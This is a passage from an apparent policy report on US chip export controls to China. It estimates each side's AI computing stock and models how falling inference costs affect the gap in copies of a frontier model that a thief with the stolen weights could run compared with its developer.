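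The American government blocked sales of the H20 to China in 2025, then allowed them again. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht set out the best argument he could find for selling the chip, without fully endorsing it. China had largely adapted to an American policy that aimed to stop it from developing frontier AI, but not from using AI to grow its economy. A ban on inference chips would suggest that the United States now wanted to hold back the Chinese economy as a whole, and China might respond with sabotage, restrictions on rare minerals or a faster timetable for Taiwan. Selling H20s would also keep Chinese companies on NVIDIA's hardware for longer, which would delay their work on making their models run smoothly on Huawei's chips. Leicht also expected Chinese factories to meet the country's demand eventually, so a ban would matter for only a few years.

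Leicht thought the most serious objection was commercial. Every H20 China buys frees a Huawei chip for export, which helps China compete with American suppliers abroad. He also considered renting H20 capacity to Chinese companies instead of selling them the chips, but doubted that China would want its economy to depend on computers that a foreign government could switch off.

Theft also creates a problem for the case Leicht describes, which relies on a distinction between chips for developing a frontier model and chips for using one. Leicht accepts that inference already blurs this distinction because it can improve a model's performance, but he argues that a country with only H20s still couldn't build a competitive frontier model. A country that had stolen one wouldn't need to build its own, and H20s would let it run more copies of the stolen model and have each copy reason for longer. Export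 controls are supposed to limit both after a theft.

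## What has happened to developers with strong models and too few chips?

Chinese AI developers are the closest real comparison to a thief who has a frontier model but few chips. Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Alibaba have strong models, use the efficiency methods described above, and face American limits on the chips they can buy. If efficient serving had made those limits unimportant, these companies should have little trouble meeting demand.

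### How a developer differs from a thief

A Chinese developer can design its own model for the chips it expects to have. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that the model seems designed around those chips' weaknesses. For example, it replaces some arithmetic with memory by looking up common token patterns in a large stored table. Someone with a stolen American model would have to adapt it to Chinese chips afterwards.

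In other ways, a thief would be better off. It wouldn't need to pre-train the model, so it could use more of its chips for serving. If the thief were a government, it could also gather chips from several companies, whereas China's developers compete with one another for them.

Demand also differs between Chinese companies and a government that has stolen a model. Chinese companies want as many customers as they can get, but many publish their weights, so other companies serve some of the users on their own chips. A government could reserve a stolen model for chosen users, but it would have to supply all the chips itself.

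### What American rules allow

The United States blocked sales of the H20 to China in 2025, allowed them again, and then created a way to sell a stronger chip, the H200, there in January 2026. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had presumed it would refuse such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips below certain limits on arithmetic and memory speed. The Institute for Progress had wanted a limit on memory speed, but this one is high enough for the H200 to qualify. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that this cap would allow nearly a million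 H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were likely to make that year.

China's government has blocked most imports of NVIDIA's H200 chips. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong because it wants companies to use domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. NVIDIA has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, even though it holds some American export licences.

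Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but didn't say whether the rule covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres then multiplied in Southeast Asia to sell computing power to Chinese customers.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, targets this business. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, a "significant volume" of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed,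 in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes:

one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At the average output of DeepSeek's 2025 service, 760 H100s could run about 41,000 copies of DeepSeek-V3. The rule therefore restricts large-scale serving as well as training, as Greenblatt thought export controls had to.

Data centres that already sold this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports. BIS reviews each application individually. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports.

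Several gaps remain:

- The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers or social media users. ChinaTalk reports that one company runs the two largest data centres for Chinese customers in the Malaysian state of Johor, and gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, TikTok's owner. BIS will have to check which of those chips only rank videos.
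- The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.
- A customer could spread its work over many small sites. BIS counts "linked" data centres together, but serving needs far less coordination between sites than training. Renting 100,000 H100s below the threshold would take about 130 separate sites, and BIS might still treat them as linked if they shared work.

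The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over such services, but Congress hasn't passed the bill.

The same rule removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government had never enforced the control, and someone stealing weights wouldn't have applied for a licence.

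### How many chips does each side have?

Published estimates cover different groups of chips, so they aren't directly comparable:

| Estimate | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Heim, 2025 | Each country's share of computing power | United States 77%, China 12% |
| Institute for Progress, before the November 2026 rule | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 2.8 million a year later |
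| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Rented chips in clusters large enough for frontier training | 1.2 million H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI's data, as counted by ChinaTalk | Growth from January to October 2026 at Johor and Batam sites with probable Chinese tenants | 0.7 million H100-equivalents |

The rental figures give a rough idea of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of it, which implies a total of about 6 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that they make up a third of the computing power usable for frontier training, which implies about 3.6 million. The Institute for Progress puts the rented share of the total at nearly a quarter, according to the Hindustan Times, which implies a total of a little over 4 million. The institute attributes another fifth to smuggled chips.

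These totals are very uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk estimated the rented share at more than a third, but lowered the figure after building a new model. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, still puts it at about 30 per cent.

If Heim's ratio of a little over six to one still held, the United States would have roughly 25 to 40 million H100-equivalents. This extrapolation is crude, because his figures date from 2025 and may treat rented chips differently. Comparisons with individual American companies and sites also suggest a large gap. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic alone was using about as much computing power at the end of 2025 as all the large clusters Chinese companies now rent.

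China's total is still 40 to 60 times the 100,000 H100-equivalents in this report's running example. At the average output of DeepSeek's 2025 service, 4 million H100-equivalents could run more than 200 million copies of DeepSeek-V3, but that would leave no chips for training, other models or ordinary business.

The November rule could slow the growth of this stock. ChinaTalk estimates that for every tenth of China's rented computing that the rule stops, China's supply for frontier training will be a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028, so stopping half would add a delay of five or six months. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, now that President Trump has pressed NVIDIA's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who stepped down as chief executive during a scandal over chip diversion and espionage.

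### How much can Huawei add?

Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Comparing these with NVIDIA's chips depends on the work. A leaked transcript of a meeting with investors has DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, valuing 16,000 Huawei chips at about 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, or four to one. Cunningham checked this ratio against published specifications and his own model of how the chips perform:

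| Comparison | Huawei chips needed to match one Blackwell chip |
|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | About 2 |
| Arithmetic and serving | 3 to 5 |
| Frontier training | 8 to 10 |

For serving models, Huawei's planned output would therefore equal 150,000 to 250,000 Blackwell chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell, as in the earlier examples, that is 375,000 to 625,000 H100-equivalents, or between a third and a half of the capacity of the large clusters that Chinese companies rent. For training, the same Huawei chips would replace only 75,000 to 94,000 Blackwells. Huawei's chips would therefore be more useful to a thief who mainly wants to run a finished model than to a developer who also has to train one.

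China lacks the manufacturing capacity to make more chips quickly. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, an analyst told The Straits Times. Fast memory is also scarce. The Chinese company CXMT has started making a type that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable.

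The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. That share could rise simply because China buys fewer foreign chips, so it is weak evidence about the total supply.

### Where capacity has run short

Several Chinese developers have had to turn customers away or limit what they can do:

- **Zhipu.** Its cap on sign-ups for its coding product, mentioned earlier, followed the release of GLM-4.7 in December 2025. The cap was 20 per cent of the previous daily number, according to the Asia Society.
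- **Moonshot AI.** It suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026. In October, it apologised for limiting use after an update.
- **DeepSeek.** Since mid-November 2026, it has restricted its chatbot, including the length of documents it will read.

Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that shortages of computing power had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

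The larger companies have mostly warned of future problems. On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of reduced access to computing power. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. He has also said Alibaba's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years.

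The November rule can't have caused the limits at Zhipu and Moonshot, which came before it. Earlier controls may have contributed, but a fast-growing company can run out of capacity even without export controls if demand exceeds its plans.

### Signs that chips matter less

Despite these shortages, Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier and kept their prices low. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that limits on chips haven't preserved America's lead. He put the gap between the countries' best models at two to three months in spring 2026, although the Hindustan Times later put it at around six months. Graylin reported that several Chinese models released early in the year cost about a tenth as much as American models of similar ability. In April, Chinese models were four of the six most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many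 companies.

Heavy use of Chinese models abroad doesn't show that China has plenty of chips, because some of OpenRouter's traffic may go to hosts outside China. Graylin himself notes that Zhipu earns more than 60 per cent of its revenue from installations on customers' premises.

Low prices also have more than one possible explanation. Efficient models cost less to run, but smaller Chinese developers are losing money and need to keep attracting investors. If a company prices so low that it has to turn customers away, its pricing causes part of the shortage. Charging more would leave fewer people waiting, though the company might lose them to a competitor.

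### What caused the shortages?

DeepSeek's traffic shows how quickly demand can use up efficiency gains. In February 2025, its service processed about 776 billion tokens in a day, including prompts and answers. From the company's revenue and prices, Cunningham estimates that its paying customers were using 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day by mid-2026. That is 4 to 13 times as many in about 17 months, even though the later figure excludes the free chatbot. If serving software had improved 1.5-fold a year on the same model, each chip would have produced less than twice as many tokens by then. To meet the rest of the demand, DeepSeek needed more chips or models that took less computing to run, and it added both.

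But serving its models may not have used up DeepSeek's chips. Cunningham estimates that its 16,000 Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash, its smaller V4 model, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger V4-Pro. He concludes that the chips could plausibly handle all of DeepSeek's inference demand at the time and much of its post-training. When DeepSeek restricted its chatbot four months later, people familiar with the matter said it was moving computing power to training.

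Cunningham estimates that training a leading model on the scale of Kimi K3 would take 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newer chips for much of a year, including experiments and post-training. That is three to six times the number that could serve DeepSeek's customers.

China's import policy also contributed to the shortage. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have as much arithmetic capacity as half of the large rented clusters, and the American government had opened a legal route for such chips. China's leaders apparently think building a domestic chip industry is worth some shortages now.

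So even with efficient models, these developers don't have enough chips for everything they want to do at the prices they charge. But it's unclear from the shortages how many chips they would need for serving alone, or how much of the shortfall comes from American controls. It would help answer both questions to know how each company divided its chips between training and serving before and after the November rule, but companies rarely publish those figures.

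A thief who skipped pre-training would avoid much of the tradeoff DeepSeek faces between using chips for training and using them to serve users. With the same number of chips and a model of similar size, the thief could serve more users than a developer that also had to train its next model. The thief would lose that advantage if the stolen model were much larger than DeepSeek's, or if the thief wanted to train a successor.

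## If everyone's costs fall, does the gap close?

When AI becomes cheaper to run, a country with few chips can do things that only countries with more chips could do before, but those countries can also use the savings to do more. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) calls these the "access effect" and the "performance effect", though it discusses data rather than running costs. A method that learns from fewer examples lets a small company match what a large one could do before, but it also gives the large company a better model. If every company can use the method, their ranking doesn't change.

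*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applied the idea to training costs. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In the paper's illustration, a large investor reaches some "Capability X" first and a mid-sized company follows. By the time an individual can afford it, the large investor has moved well past it.

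This basic framework assumes that each actor can use only the AI models it trains. Someone who steals a model gets the developer's capability at once, so the two effects apply instead to the number of copies each side can run. The access effect determines how soon the thief can run as many copies as the developer's side runs today, and the performance effect determines how many the developer's side will be running by then.

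### Equal savings and the ratio of copies

The developer's advantage in running copies is

ratio = (developer's chips × copies per chip) ÷ (holder's chips × copies per chip)

In the example used throughout, the developer's side runs 100 million copies and the holder of the stolen model runs 10 million. Equal gains in copies per chip keep that ratio at ten to one but widen the absolute difference. After three years of 1.5-fold annual gains, the developer's side runs 338 million copies and the holder 34 million, so the difference has grown from 90 million copies to 304 million. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the same point about competing AI companies.

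The time the holder needs to reach the developer's starting output is

years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Yearly gain | Years needed | Support for this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | The highest rate measured for unchanged weights on established chips |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | Unchanged weights on a new type of chip, for about the first year |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | Mostly newly trained models, from the MIT group's estimate of algorithmic progress |
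| 5-fold | 1.4 | Falling prices, which also reflect new models, cheaper chips and lower margins |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | The same, at the top of the MIT group's range |

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the think tank CNAS, gives another widely quoted rate. It estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, which would cover a tenfold gap in 27 months. But the rate applies to training new models, so it doesn't measure how many copies of a stolen model a chip can run.

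Software alone probably couldn't deliver a tenfold gain on the same weights at any speed. The chips generating answers in DeepSeek's 2025 service already reached about 14 per cent of the arithmetic ceiling for conversations of that length, so software could improve on that by at most about sevenfold. The holder would need more chips or a change to the model, such as sparse attention, to go further.

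### What happens when both sides buy chips

Neither side's stock of chips stands still. If both sides make the same savings, then

ratio after t years = 10 × (developer's yearly chip growth ÷ holder's yearly chip growth)^t

The next table adds growing chip stocks to a 1.5-fold yearly gain in software on both sides:

| Holder's chips grow | Developer's chips grow | Ratio after three years | Years until the holder reaches the developer's starting output |
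|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 10 to 1 | 2.1 |
| 2-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 34 to 1 | 2.1 |
| 3-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 3 to 1 | 1.5 |

In the middle case, the holder reaches 100 million copies in about two years, when the developer's side is running 2.3 billion. The controls would have failed to keep the holder from 100 million copies, but the gap would have more than doubled, so critics and defenders could each truthfully cite one result.

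Leading American developers have been adding chips even faster than in these examples. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. Worldwide AI computing has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

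Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is close in size to the holder's fleet in the example. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026 and projects 141,000 in early 2028. This growth is much slower than OpenAI's, though a government could also gather chips from other sites.

For whole countries, the trend is less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or roughly seven to one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will rise from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031. Its assumptions for other regions leave the United States with about 69 per cent, a ratio of under five to one. The forecast measures computing by electrical power, which overstates China's position if its chips do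 less work per watt. The narrowing would come from China adding chips faster, not from cheaper inference.

China's own factories can't produce that growth soon. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 880,000 H100-equivalents that year and NVIDIA 23 million, a ratio of 26 to one. Much of Huawei's output depended on foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with nearly 100 million for NVIDIA. Both ratios are much larger than the ratio between the countries' existing stocks, so China would fall further behind if Huawei were its only supplier. But NVIDIA sells to the whole world, and China also rents chips, smuggles them and buys from other domestic companies.

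Huawei's gap with NVIDIA is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. On the same assumption about Chinese-made memory, Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's output would be about 71 times that of Huawei's in 2026 and 32 times in 2028. The speed at which a model generates text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so a gap measured in H100-equivalents can overstate China's disadvantage in serving a stolen model.

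### When extra copies add little

A ten-to-one advantage in copies matters less if the developer's side has little use for its extra ones. Suppose that AI could do a limited amount of useful work in each country, and that

share of the possible benefit = copies ÷ (copies + 50 million)

With 10 million copies, the holder gets 17 per cent of the possible benefit, while the developer's side gets 67 per cent with 100 million. The 50 million is illustrative. The table compares this case with two others in which the benefit has no limit:

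| How the benefit grows | Developer's advantage at the start | After both save 10-fold | After both save 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to copies | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Threefold for every tenfold increase in copies | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Towards a limit, as in the formula | 4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

(Savings this large would need new models as well as better software.)

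The second row roughly matches the AI Futures Project's estimate for AI research. Diminishing returns make the developer's advantage smaller than its lead in chips, but equal savings don't shrink it any further. Savings close the gap only in the third row, where the benefit approaches a limit.

A group at MIT has worked out the general case for training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argued that the returns to computing diminish so strongly that models trained on small budgets will eventually perform about as well as the best ones, even if the leaders' budgets grow exponentially faster. The group's follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), showed that this depends on the measure of performance. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap always shrinks to nothing eventually. If it has no limit and grows smoothly,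 the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log(computing)), which is extremely slow.

The double logarithm arises because the two budgets grow at different rates. Suppose one doubles every year and the other triples, so after t years they are 2^t and 3^t. Their logarithms are t × log 2 and t × log 3, and the second is always 1.58 times the first. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so the gap never closes. If the ratio of the budgets stayed at ten to one, a single logarithm would be enough to produce a constant difference.

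The same skill can have a limit on one measure and none on another. In chess, a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so a larger computer gains nothing against human players, but extra computing can still help against another chess program. Tucker and colleagues gave a similar example with accuracy, which can't exceed 100 per cent. Raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the average number of tasks completed before the first mistake from 99 to 999. This difference would matter to a holder running long chains of automated work, but may not matter to one translating routine paperwork.

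Fogelson and colleagues extend their argument to the computing a model uses on each task. Benchmark scores have a maximum, so a side that can run longer reasoning should eventually lose its lead on any fixed set of questions. But they leave open how the gap in economic returns changes if the side with more computing uses the extra to do more tasks. That question is more important for a thief with the same model as the developer, and the answer probably differs between industries.

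Even where the gap closes, it can take a long time. Fogelson and colleagues note that on measures with a limit, the leader's advantage usually rises before it falls. The formula with the 50-million figure follows the same pattern. If the holder had started with 1 million copies and the developer's side with 10 million, their shares would have been 2 and 17 per cent, a gap of 15 points. Tenfold savings would have widened the gap to 50 points, and further savings would eventually have narrowed it.

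Something other than chips may limit the developer's side. If businesses adopted AI so slowly that only 50 million of its 100 million copies had work, its advantage would be five to one. A fivefold fall in costs would let the holder run 50 million too, erasing the advantage if adoption hadn't sped up in the meantime. With costs falling 1.5-fold a year, that would take about four years. But if research is short of chips for experiments, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cheaper serving frees chips for experiments on both sides, and the developer's side still has ten times as many.

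Some direct competitions reward whoever is ahead, even if the lead is small. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading and courtroom argument as examples. They also suggest that a leader whose models are hardly better than its attackers' could still use its larger supply of chips to run more copies for defence, for example to find software flaws before the attackers do. This would preserve some of the value of a ten-to-one advantage after a theft. It wouldn't help where attack is much easier than defence, which they think may be true of biological weapons.

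### When one side saves more than the other

Savings change the ratio of copies only if one side saves more than the other. Better hardware currently favours the developer. In the earlier comparison of DeepSeek results on H100s and NVIDIA's GB200 cabinets, a tenfold lead in H100-equivalents became a 13- to 19-fold lead in output. NVIDIA's lead over Huawei in arithmetic per chip is also growing, and Epoch AI expects that lead, on paper, to rise from about 7-fold in 2026 to 17.5-fold in 2027.

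The holder has a stronger reason to economise. Chinese developers have to get the most out of each chip, and the problems they find could help Huawei improve its software, which is far less mature than NVIDIA's. Epoch AI thinks this could raise the real performance of Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, although Chinese companies still choose NVIDIA's chips when they can get them. A large improvement from a poor starting point would mainly bring Huawei's chips closer to their specified performance.

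A shortage of chips doesn't make a company better at research in general. *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with more chips can run more experiments and hire more of the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Most of this evidence concerns training, where experiments use a lot of computing. The software that serves models takes less computing to test, so a small team has a better chance of improving it.

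If the developer's output per chip grew 1.5-fold a year, the holder's would have to grow 2.4-fold a year to close a tenfold gap in five years through better software. That amounts to about 76-fold growth over the whole period, several times more than the arithmetic ceiling allows on the same weights.

Copying can keep the holder from falling far behind the developer in software, but can't put it ahead. Suppose software improves 1.5-fold a year and the holder adopts each of the developer's improvements a year late. The holder's chips then always produce two-thirds as much as they would with the latest software, so the ratio of the developer's copies to the holder's stays at 15 to one instead of ten to one. If the developer's software approaches a technical limit, the holder catches up, and the ratio falls back to ten to one. American companies can also copy from DeepSeek by reading its papers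 and using its published tools, and Epoch AI notes that the big developers still follow published research closely.

Epoch AI found that one kind of copying, distillation from a stronger model, does favour companies with fewer chips. It guessed that distillation could shrink a tenfold disadvantage several-fold, but not eliminate it. Stealing the model itself goes further than distilling it, so the thief has no more of this advantage to gain after the theft. The developer could then pull ahead again by running more copies of the model to speed up its own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought such gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

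### What the two sides of the policy debate can show

Critics of chip controls often point to DeepSeek. Chatham House argues that its cheap and capable models show Chinese developers adapting to limits on hardware, as Huawei did in 2023 when it released the Mate 60 Pro phone despite controls on 5G technology. Both examples support the absolute claim that controls didn't keep China from reaching a useful level of technology, but they don't show that China is catching up in the amount of AI it can run. Chatham House also accepts that controls limit the computing available to Chinese companies.

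Chatham House's point about smuggling bears more directly on the relative claim, because smuggled chips add only to China's stock. The median estimate in *Geopolitics of AI* is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Without them, the American lead would have been 50% larger. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chatham House also argues that countries gain from AI by putting it to use quickly, and that smaller models are good enough for many purposes. If so, many uses have a limit like the one in the formula above, and absolute numbers matter more than ratios. But Chatham House does not measure the benefit of extra computing.

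Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, examined the argument that efficient models had removed the need for huge numbers of advanced chips. It replied that efficient methods complement computing power rather than replace it, because developers elsewhere would adopt them and use the savings to build larger models. This supports the relative claim, although Rhodium relied on developers' past behavior rather than a measurement of both sides' gains. OpenAI's more than fourfold expansion in 2025 fits the prediction.

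Rhodium was less confident that controls would keep China short of chips. Foreign companies were still servicing the machines in Chinese chip factories, which could help those factories produce more. If controls failed in this way, the gap would narrow because China had more chips, not because inference had become cheaper.

Egan argues that total computing power is a lasting advantage. The country with the most can train the best models, run more copies and do more experiments, and each of these helps it extend its lead. She found that the cost of training a model to a given ability halves every eight months. This supports the critics' absolute claim, because countries with less computing power can reach that ability in time. The growing cost of the best models suggests that the leader can stay ahead, which supports the relative claim. She expected the gap in quality between American and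 Chinese models to widen if these trends continued, but theft would close that gap.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* bases its case on production, claiming that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of NVIDIA's output. That looks exaggerated, because Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at nearly 4 per cent of NVIDIA's, and a hundredfold increase would take it well past NVIDIA's current output. Still, nobody expects Huawei to grow that fast, and both sources support the relative claim for chips made in China.

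Imports could change the ratio much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s have 30 times the arithmetic capacity of the holder's fleet in the example. So far, China's own restrictions have kept most H200s out.
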